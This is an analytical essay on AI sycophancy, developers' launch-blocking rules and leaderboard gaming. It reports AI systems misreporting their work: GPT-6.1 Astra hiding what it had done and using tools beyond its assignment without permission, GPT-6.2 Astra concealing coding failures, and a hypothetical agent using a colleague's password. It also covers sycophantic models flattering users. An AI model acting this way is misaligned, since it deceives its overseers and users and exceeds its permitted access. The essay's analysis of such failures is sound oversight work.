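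In all three experiments, the sycophantic answers received average ratings about 9 to 15% higher. In the live chat, the average intention to use the model again for similar questions was 13% higher in the sycophantic group, or 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random person from the sycophantic group would report a stronger intention to return than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. An A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect a difference of this size, and a developer who relied on the result would choose the sycophantic model.

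The same answers made people worse at handling the dispute. After the live chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic version were about one point out of seven more convinced that they were right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

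The preference may be weaker in practice than these numbers suggest, because the alternative was harsh. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions for the live chat. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would enjoy being judged the second way, especially over an ambiguous conflict. A fairer comparison would be a model that let the user explain fully and then prompted them to consider the other person's view, but the experiments had no such condition. They also measured what people intended to do after a single session, not whether they came back.

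Even so, the Arena votes that Meta's researchers studied point in the same direction. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so it is fairly safe to conclude that a developer who maximises approval on personal questions will get more sycophancy than it should want.

Cheng and colleagues found that people called the sycophantic model and the critical one objective or fair about equally often. An opt-in phase would therefore not reliably catch this kind of sycophancy, because volunteers can report only what they notice. They would notice HH's gushing praise, but they might miss measured, sensible-sounding replies that take their side every time.

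Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of tone. In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, they wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and personal, the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The harm came from the content of the replies. A developer could therefore make a chatbot friendlier without making it more sycophantic, but could not remove the harm just by making it colder.

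### Approval or a choice of tone

The GPT-4o affair can be read as a sign that user approval still took priority. OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic, since its offline sycophancy score was nearly three times that of GPT-5's fast model, but brought it back within a day because customers complained. The company had commercial reasons to listen to them. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

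Those incentives grew stronger after the reforms. In December 2025, two months after the "Code Orange" message, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put ChatGPT's quality ahead of projects such as advertising. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should top Arena, where users' votes set the ranking.

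Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for engagement, but the quoted words don't go that far. User signals include complaints about wrong answers, and a company can use feedback better by giving less weight to praise. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But seven months earlier, the company had traced a serious failure partly to a reward based on users' ratings. A call for more use of such signals, tied to a leaderboard of votes, at least shows that its leaders still wanted to maximise approval.

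The other reading is that OpenAI gave adults a legitimate choice. In April 2025, OpenAI had argued that no single default could suit 500 million people. Someone who writes fiction with a chatbot may want a lively partner, while someone else may want short, plain answers. On this view, overriding such tastes is paternalistic, and a company should instead choose a careful default and let users change it. OpenAI did keep GPT-5 as the default despite the protests, which a company guided only by user approval might not have done.

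This defence works well for the personality settings and much less well for GPT-4o. People can tell whether they like the tone of a setting called "friendly". GPT-4o combined its tone with a strong tendency to agree, and the Science experiments suggest that people often mistake such agreement for a fair opinion. They can hardly consent to a bias they don't notice. The other person in the quarrel, who never gets an apology, had no say in which model was used.

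GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI had changed its thinking. By then the company had newer models with some of GPT-4o's appeal, and few people still used the old one, so dropping it lost the company little approval overall. OpenAI lost more approval by keeping GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, when users were angry and competitors were gaining.

OpenAI could test whether its later models became warmer without becoming more agreeable by running the same sycophancy test on every personality setting and publishing the scores. If "friendly" did no worse than the default, users could choose a warmer tone without more sycophancy. If it scored close to GPT-4o, OpenAI would have brought back GPT-4o's sycophancy as an option.

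## Deciding when a behaviour problem blocks a launch

Even with a sycophancy score for each personality setting, somebody would have to decide how agreeable a model can be before it is unfit to release. In May 2025 OpenAI promised that problems of this kind could block a launch. It has since cancelled one major model because of the model's deception and unauthorised actions, but there is no public case of it stopping a launch because a model flattered people.

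### What the promise changed

Before OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, its blocking tests mostly covered malicious users. A sycophantic model can easily pass such tests, since most of the people it flatters are asking ordinary questions. OpenAI mainly tracked hallucination and deception rather than blocking launches over them, so a candidate model could ship even if it invented more facts than its predecessor.

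OpenAI's promise covers hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. OpenAI said it would "formally consider" such issues as blocking concerns, which it could do by discussing them at the launch meeting. It also said it would "commit to blocking launches" based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, which would at some point require it to stop a model's release.

Neither wording specifies how bad a problem must be to block a launch. Every language model sometimes invents facts, so read literally, a rule that hallucination blocks a launch would block every launch. OpenAI admitted in the same post that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

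### What a working rule needs

A rule for blocking a launch needs either a threshold or a named person who decides. A threshold works for faults that the developer can already measure. For example, on the sycophancy test OpenAI used for GPT-5, a limit of 0.10 would have passed both main GPT-5 models and rejected GPT-4o. If nobody has measured the fault yet, as with whatever made HH feel odd to some testers, a named person should decide. Personality problems can be of either kind, so a rule for them probably needs both a threshold and a named person.

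A rule for blocking launches also has to define what counts as a launch. OpenAI released no new model when it brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, so a rule that covers only new candidate models would not have applied.

Next, the developer has to choose what to compare a candidate's score with. A fixed limit treats every candidate alike, but a sensible one is hard to set when scores depend heavily on which prompts are in the test. Comparing the candidate with the current model avoids this problem but lets behaviour get a little worse with each release. The developer could instead compare it with the best of the last several models, which prevents slow decline but will sometimes block a model because a predecessor got a lucky score.

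Any rule for blocking a launch also needs a way to grant exceptions, because a candidate model may be slightly worse on one test but fix something dangerous in the model it replaces. Whoever grants the exception should write down the reason before launch, along with a result that would cancel the exception, because a developer can always find a reason afterwards. Publishing that record would let outsiders judge the reason too.

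### GPT-5.5 Instant shipped with two significant declines

In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant with worse scores than its predecessor in several categories of disallowed content. OpenAI tested four generations of Instant models on difficult prompts drawn from real use. Each score is the share of answers that did not break its policies, so higher is better. Five of the eight categories show the problem:

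| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Significant fall from GPT-5.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | yes |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 | no |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | no |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | no |

The share of answers that broke policy rose from 13.3% to 29.7% for gore and from 14.3% to 19.4% for sexual content. Because the prompts are so difficult, the rates in ordinary use would be far lower.

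OpenAI said it considered the launch safe because it ran these tests on the model alone, whereas ChatGPT adds safeguards around the model, including one meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. ChatGPT also further restricts sexual content and gore for people OpenAI believes may be under 18. OpenAI cites no extra safeguard to protect adults from gore, the category with the larger decline.

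OpenAI gave other reasons for discounting bad results. It said a fall in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant, and it called a drop in resistance to jailbreaks "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising that test. Each reason is plausible, but together they could excuse almost any bad result unless the company decides in advance which reasons it will accept.

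Statistical significance is a particularly awkward basis for a blocking rule. The score for hate fell by 7.7 points and OpenAI did not flag it, while the score for sexual content fell by only 5.1 points and OpenAI did. The likely explanation is that the test for hate has fewer prompts. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which gives both models the same prompts and looks only at those where one passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each of these prompts is as likely to favour one model as the other. When all $k$ of them favour the older model, the probability of a result at least that lopsided is

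$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}.$$

The extremism test probably has 53 prompts, since failing one would give a score of 0.981 and failing three would give 0.943. GPT-5.3 Instant passed them all. Three new failures would give $p = 0.25$, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and five would give 0.0625, which still isn't significant. A model could therefore fall from a perfect score to 0.906 on this test without triggering a rule that blocks significant declines, and the rule is even easier to pass on a test with fewer prompts.

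Reversing the burden of proof would fix this. The developer would have to show that a candidate is not worse by more than some margin, as with guardrail metrics in ordinary A/B tests. Even a perfect score on 53 prompts would then not quite rule out a true failure rate of 5%, because a model with that rate passes all 53 about 7% of the time. Developers would therefore have a good incentive to write more prompts.

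The choice of comparison model also matters for the test on sexual content involving minors, where the score fell with every release in the table. OpenAI tested for statistical significance only against GPT-5.3 Instant and found no significant change, but the failure rate had risen from 7.6% to 19% since GPT-5.1 Instant.

These are all categories of content, so the case is only indirect evidence about personality. But it does show that a significant decline is not enough by itself to stop a launch, even in areas OpenAI has tested for years. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing numbers that make a new product look worse. It says the tests check that the model meets its "safety bar", but it gives no figure for the bar, so readers can't tell whether 0.703 cleared it or the safeguards made up for a failure.

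The main excuse in this case would hardly work for sycophancy. A separate program can detect graphic content in an answer and withhold it. To detect flattery, it would have to assess whether the praise was deserved, for example by judging the user's business plan. And if a model flatters in a large share of its answers, withholding those answers would leave little of the product. Developers have to correct most personality faults in the model itself, so it is more important that they be willing to stop the launch.

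### A blocking test before staff use the model

For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI added a much earlier check. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the steps it took to secure the model. Alignment here means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend and stays within the limits they set. After passing this evaluation, models of this class went through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made them more widely available to its staff as coding agents. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet the new safeguards until it complied.

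The immediate reason was Astra's skill at hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. A model that can break into well-protected systems can do damage from inside the company.

Testing early also makes it easier to stop a model. By the time a candidate reaches its launch meeting, the company may have a date, a price and a marketing campaign, and people will have made plans around it. Stopping a model before anyone has started to use it is much less disruptive, so the people who decide are under less pressure to find an exception.

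In its description of the process, OpenAI doesn't give a passing score or say who decides whether a model passes. The process also concerns how a model behaves as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools, and nothing in the description suggests that a model would fail for flattering a user. But a developer could run a sycophancy test at the same point, when a bad score would be easy to act on.

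### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI abandoned its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on 28 September.

According to Gangwar's summary of Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, Jain described two problems. The model didn't follow its operators' instructions closely enough to be safe, and it showed "higher levels of deception", trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

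The faults may have come from the same training that made the model useful. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). Suppose an agent has to update a sales report but lacks access to the database. An agent that gives up easily will stop and ask, while a persistent one may find a colleague's password in a shared file and use it to finish the job. The persistent agent would score higher on a test that counts finished tasks.

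Agents that ignore restrictions pose a problem similar to sycophancy. OpenAI wanted answers that people liked, and flattery was one way to produce them. It also wanted agents that finish their work, and ignoring a restriction is sometimes the quickest way to finish. In both cases the developer can change what it rewards, or it can check for the unwanted shortcut and cancel a model that takes it.

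The check was serious. Deception is one of the four problems named in the 2025 promise, and failing to follow instructions arguably falls under another, unreliability. In early 2025 OpenAI had mostly just tracked deception, but now deception had helped to stop a flagship model. If Jain's statement that the model didn't "quite" meet the bar is literally true, OpenAI gave up a model that nearly met it.

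There are reasons to be more cautious about what the case proves. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, while technology companies were under pressure over the misuse of their models, so it had something to gain from looking careful. It had also just released GPT-6 Astra, so customers already had a new model. And it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Jain's explanation may still be true, but OpenAI had less to lose by cancelling the model than it would have had without another new one to sell.

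Jain's account also leaves unclear which part of the process caught the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed the new alignment tests, or it may have passed them and misbehaved later, when researchers gave it longer tasks. In the second case, the tests would have missed a problem that people then noticed.

The cancellation applied to only one GPT-6.1 model. In October, OpenAI released a system card for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The addendum includes a test of whether the model avoids deceiving users.

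### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main safety findings from the new model's system card. These findings compare the model with GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, and include no mention of a fix for the deception or any other fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

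GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted the conditions under which both models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers this a partial fix.

GPT-6.2 Astra was less honest about its own work than the model it replaced. It and the other new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where "blocker" probably means an obstacle in the model's work, not a reason to block a launch. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report in The New Stack, a software news site, that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline doesn't specify what the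 model was compared with, though GPT-6 Astra seems the obvious candidate.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for hiding what it had done, then released another model that conceals problems more often than the current one. The two decisions can be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse, and leaving an obstacle out of a report is less serious than using tools without permission and covering it up. OpenAI may also have judged that a programmer who runs the tests will discover a hidden coding failure soon enough. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether both decisions followed one standard.

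Publishing those scores would be the easiest way to show the threshold for blocking a launch. Even if OpenAI never stated the threshold, readers would know that it lay between a failing score and a passing score on the same test. Publishing the failing score would reveal little about a product the company had decided not to sell.

Users also complained about other behaviour named in the promise. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes developers who found the model unstable, poor at communicating and more prone to hallucination. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable eight minutes after launch, when he had had little time to test it. The model came second on Artificial Analysis's composite benchmark,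 with 62 points to the leader's 65.

As in April 2025, the metrics were good and people complained about the model's behaviour, but these complaints are much weaker evidence of a bad decision. Developers with large followings are not typical users, and some of them may have just disliked a change in style. OpenAI also kept this model available, whereas it had withdrawn HH within days. Still, the episode shows that a rule about reliability and personality is hard to apply without a threshold. Mollick and Shumer thought the model's behaviour was bad, OpenAI evidently thought it was good enough, and the promise gives no way to settle the disagreement.

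The day after the launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safety process. It describes a series of protections: isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. None of these is devoted to how a model talks to its users, which was the subject of the May 2025 promise.

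### Whether personality has ever stopped a launch

There is still no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch over sycophancy or another personality fault. It withdrew HH only after releasing it. The closest case is "adult mode", which OpenAI shelved after advisers warned about emotional dependence and other problems, but this was a feature rather than a model, and investors had also objected. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite a slightly lower score for emotional reliance.

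The lack of examples is weak evidence that the rule has no effect. Companies seldom announce that they rejected a candidate and trained a better one, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra through a newspaper. To see how little the silence proves, suppose that the rule blocks one candidate in ten for its personality and that the public hears about one block in five. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI released about 15 models and updates. The chance of hearing about no blocks among 15 candidates would be

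$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.2)^{15} \approx 0.74.$$

We would therefore expect no public reports of blocked launches about 75% of the time, even if the rule worked well. If every block became public, that chance would drop to 21%, and the lack of reports would be stronger evidence that the rule wasn't working. These figures are invented, but the lack of reports is uninformative whenever few blocks become public.

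A rule can also work without blocking a launch, if engineers fix problems early because they know the rule exists. GPT-5's low sycophancy scores are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with OpenAI having changed the training for reasons unrelated to the rule.

OpenAI's different treatment of deception and sycophancy may have a commercial explanation. A business that gives an agent access to its files has strong reasons to avoid one that lies about its work, so cancelling a deceptive agent protects future sales. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost, and customers who buy an agent for those uses need to trust it. Many users enjoy sycophancy, however, so blocking a launch over it would mean giving up a model that people had rated highly, and no known case shows whether OpenAI would do that.

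### Who can hold a developer to the rule

OpenAI made its May 2025 promise voluntarily and can change or drop it. The company now has written obligations for a narrower set of dangers. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a document explaining how it meets new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they don't.

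OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains most of what a working rule needs:

- **Threshold:** For three kinds of risk, OpenAI sets out tiers of capability in words, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon.
- **Decision:** If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough.
- **Record:** The company writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail.
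- **Responsibility:** One OpenAI company answers for compliance in the United States and another, based in Ireland, for compliance in the EU.
- **Changes:** OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

The 2025 behaviour rule has no published equivalent of these. Under the framework, a company that wanted an exception would at least have to write down when its reason for the exception would no longer apply. For GPT-5.5 Instant's gore score, OpenAI might have to name the rate of bad answers in live use at which it would withdraw the model.

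But the framework addresses severe harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes a model's ability to deceive and to act without authorisation, so GPT-6.1 Astra's faults at least resemble something OpenAI has a legal reason to monitor.

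OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This leaves out sycophancy, such as a chatbot telling a lonely person what they want to hear. Manipulation is also the only category without tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand, so even a broader definition would not give it a reason to stop a launch.

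The requirement of a single incident is another obstacle. Sycophancy harms people who don't know one another, in separate conversations over weeks or months. The three deaths that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among people in crisis were spread out in this way. A lawyer could argue that one faulty update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is a single incident, however many conversations are involved. That argument might work for a sudden change like HH, where the harm follows an update with a known date. It would be much harder to make about GG, the milder version that OpenAI restored.

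Small updates present a similar problem. OpenAI promises to revise its safety report on a model sold in the EU if it has reason to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering, but not more capable of anything dangerous, would probably not require a revision. OpenAI had expected HH to be a subtle change.

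State attorneys general may be better placed to act on sycophancy. In December 2025 a group of them wrote to AI developers about sycophantic outputs. The letter isn't binding, but attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under consumer protection laws. These laws generally forbid deceptive claims about a product, and they apply without a threshold of 50 deaths. If OpenAI tells the public that it blocks models with serious personality faults and then knowingly ships one, a state could use that statement as evidence against it.

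The case would be difficult to win, because OpenAI never said how sycophantic a model must be before the company blocks its launch. If it had published a limit of 0.10 and shipped a model that scored 0.15, an attorney general would need little more than the two numbers. Without a published limit, OpenAI could answer that it had considered the problem and judged it acceptable. Proving otherwise would take internal records, such as the testers' objections and the replies to them. The families and users now suing over GPT-4o might obtain such records through the courts, but only for a launch that has already gone wrong.

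## Leaderboard rules on which models may be ranked

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model breaks its launch rule, but a leaderboard's operators have some outside power over developers because they can refuse to rank a model. Arena promised stricter rules in April 2025, after Meta took second place with an unreleased model. By late 2026, a developer had to release the model that Arena's voters had judged to get a ranking, but it could still test many private variants on those voters first and release the one they liked best.

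### How Arena turns votes into scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, then picks the better of two anonymous answers or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also rates players in sports and online games. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena, explain the method. Each model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that it beats model $j$ is

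$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win a share of their battles equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the time, and a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time. Because many models have similar scores, a slight difference in how often people prefer a model's answers can move it several places.

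The score can compare two models that have never met, as long as they share opponents. The votes must be a fair sample, however, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several attempts to clean them up. In July 2025 Arena strengthened the filters that discard prompts asking a model to identify itself (under 4% of votes) and surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10%). It also changed the weighting so that models with many battles no longer dominate the calculation. In September it began to drop votes from users whose voting looked arbitrary. The score still measures only what Arena's users like, but these changes make it a better measure of that.

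### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Arena scores are still called Elo, after an older rating system). That score put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the experimental version wasn't the one people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers found in Meta's small print that the version it sent to Arena was "optimized for conversationality".

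Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer and more heavily formatted than other models' answers, often with emoticons. Arena's style control adjustment tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the scores. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points.

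Arena then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it placed behind older models such as GPT-4o. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference, since the scores in between were often close together. Still, developers choosing a model could learn almost nothing from the original ranking about the version they could use. Willison, who had been impressed by the second place, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

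Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to early problems in the software running the models. In these replies, neither explained why Meta had advertised one version's score when announcing another.

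It is debatable whether Meta explicitly broke Arena's rules, though The Verge concluded that it hadn't. LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, had published a policy that the leaderboard would include only models with open weights, a public programming interface (API) or a public service. The experimental Maverick had none of these. But the policy didn't define when two versions count as the same model, so Meta could argue that "Maverick" was public. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena blamed Meta's "interpretation of our policy" and promised to update the rules.

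### How many variants Meta tried

At the end of April, Singh and colleagues published their study of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They had noticed many models on Arena under unfamiliar code names. To identify the developers, they collected battles from January to March 2025, asked the anonymous models who had made them and counted only consistent answers. This method can misattribute a model because language models sometimes name the wrong developer.

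The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, the month before the Llama 4 launch. They found 10 from Google. Meta's count rises to 43 with the inclusion of Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Several authors, including the first, work for Cohere, which develops language models and competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and they began the study after complaining to Arena that it showed one of Cohere's models to users too rarely. Other authors work at Princeton, Stanford and other research institutions. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the interpretation carefully, but probably not to doubt the count, which Arena did not include in its list of disputed claims.

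Singh and colleagues argue that a developer gains an unfair advantage by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. They first simulated this, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from testing twenty in a later passage. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. Arena said it was working with the researchers on amendments, so the figures may come from different drafts.

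The discrepancy supports one of Arena's objections. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, points out that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. The simulation illustrates how the advantage arises but can't show how large it was for Meta.

The researchers also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different candidates for a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between.

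Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was only noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, and two identical models measured with that precision would differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that a developer could publish whichever score came out higher by chance. The larger gap between the two different candidates is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them, though one pair is weak evidence.

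### How much of the advantage fresh votes remove

Because of the winner's curse, the highest score among several privately tested variants tends to overstate that variant's true score, even when all the variants are equally good. With ten equally good variants and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds the true score by 1.54 standard errors on average.

To turn that into points, assume that the variants face evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known. After $n$ votes, the standard error is roughly

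$$e \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for a variant and typically more. The expected gain from luck alone is then:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Arena ran a simulation with starting conditions set from real votes and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The rough formula gives 14, so Arena's figure is believable.

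New votes after release reduce this gain because the variant wasn't chosen based on them. If luck raised the chosen variant's score by 17 points over its first 1,000 votes, the pooled score after 2,000 new votes would be only about 6 points too high. If Arena counted only the new votes, the bias would disappear. It can do this, and in July 2026 it recalculated one Anthropic model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

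So far this favours Arena. Its simulation, however, used identical variants, and nobody builds 27 identical variants. Suppose instead that the variants' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points and that each gets 1,000 votes. On average, the best of ten will appear to lead the group's average by

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{15^2 + 11^2} \approx 29 \text{ points}.$$

About 10 of these points are luck, which fresh votes will remove. The other 19 reflect voters' real preference for this variant, so they will remain after a million votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same distinction and calls the second part "not a problem", because helping developers select the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

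Whether the lasting lead is a problem depends on why voters prefer the winning variant. If differences in flattery and accuracy each account for half of the variance in the true scores, and the two are unrelated, then on average half of the lasting lead, or between 9 and 10 points, comes from flattery. Collecting more votes cannot correct this, because voters favour the flattery.

### What Arena accepted from its critics

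Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena adopted one of them and part of another:

| Recommendation | Arena's position in 2025 | Policy in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score, with no withdrawals | Publishes scores only for public models | Private results and withdrawal still allowed |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test as many as capacity allows | No published cap |
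| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion | Will explain retirements more clearly | No quotas |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Shows the best models more often, for users' benefit | Usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Agreed | Public list |

The first two recommendations would have directly limited the best-of-ten strategy. If Meta had been required to publish all 27 scores, readers could have seen how exceptional the winner was. Arena objected that it had always published results only for models the public can use. A score for a model that will never be released is of little use to someone choosing a chatbot, but it helps readers judge how far to trust the winner's score.

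Arena also rejected the charge that it had an undisclosed policy. It was mostly right, because its 2024 policy openly allowed developers to test anonymous models, see the results privately and withdraw. But the policy didn't mention testing several variants at once, and Arena promised to mention it explicitly. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including image-reading ones, since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested.

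They also argued about data. Private testing offers a second advantage here, because each variant that a developer puts on Arena receives users' prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

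Arena objected that the result was weak evidence about live votes because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by another model. That objection was fair in 2025, but in October 2026 Arena published research in which it trained image generators on 5 million of its users' votes, combined with explicit quality criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live image leaderboard. The added criteria may have helped, and the finding may not apply to conversation, but training on Arena's votes can evidently help raise a model's position on Arena.

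### The 2024 and 2026 policies compared

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, is stricter than the 2024 version in most of the relevant clauses. Two intermediate versions help date the changes: LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from about mid-2025, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, from 30 April 2026.

| Subject | 2024 policy | October 2026 policy | When it changed |
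|---|---|---|---|
| Models that Arena ranks | Public models only | Public models, plus models due for release within two weeks | Between mid-2025 and April 2026 |
| Is the tested model the released one? | No rule | For early rankings, the developer confirms in writing that they are identical | Between mid-2025 and April 2026 |
| If the models differ | No rule | Arena removes the model until it can test it again | Between mid-2025 and April 2026 |
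| Access | Two weeks on Arena | Developer provides access for 30 days | Between mid-2025 and April 2026 |
| Scores based on votes from before release | No label | "Preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive | 18 September 2025 |
| Retired models | No list promised | Public list | 15 June 2025 |
| Several private variants | Not mentioned | Allowed | By mid-2025 |
| Private results and withdrawal | Allowed | Allowed | No change |

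The changelog gives an exact date for the introduction of the preliminary label but not for that of the written confirmation. Arena promised on 8 April 2025 to prevent another case like Meta's, but its mid-2025 policy still had no clause on written confirmation.

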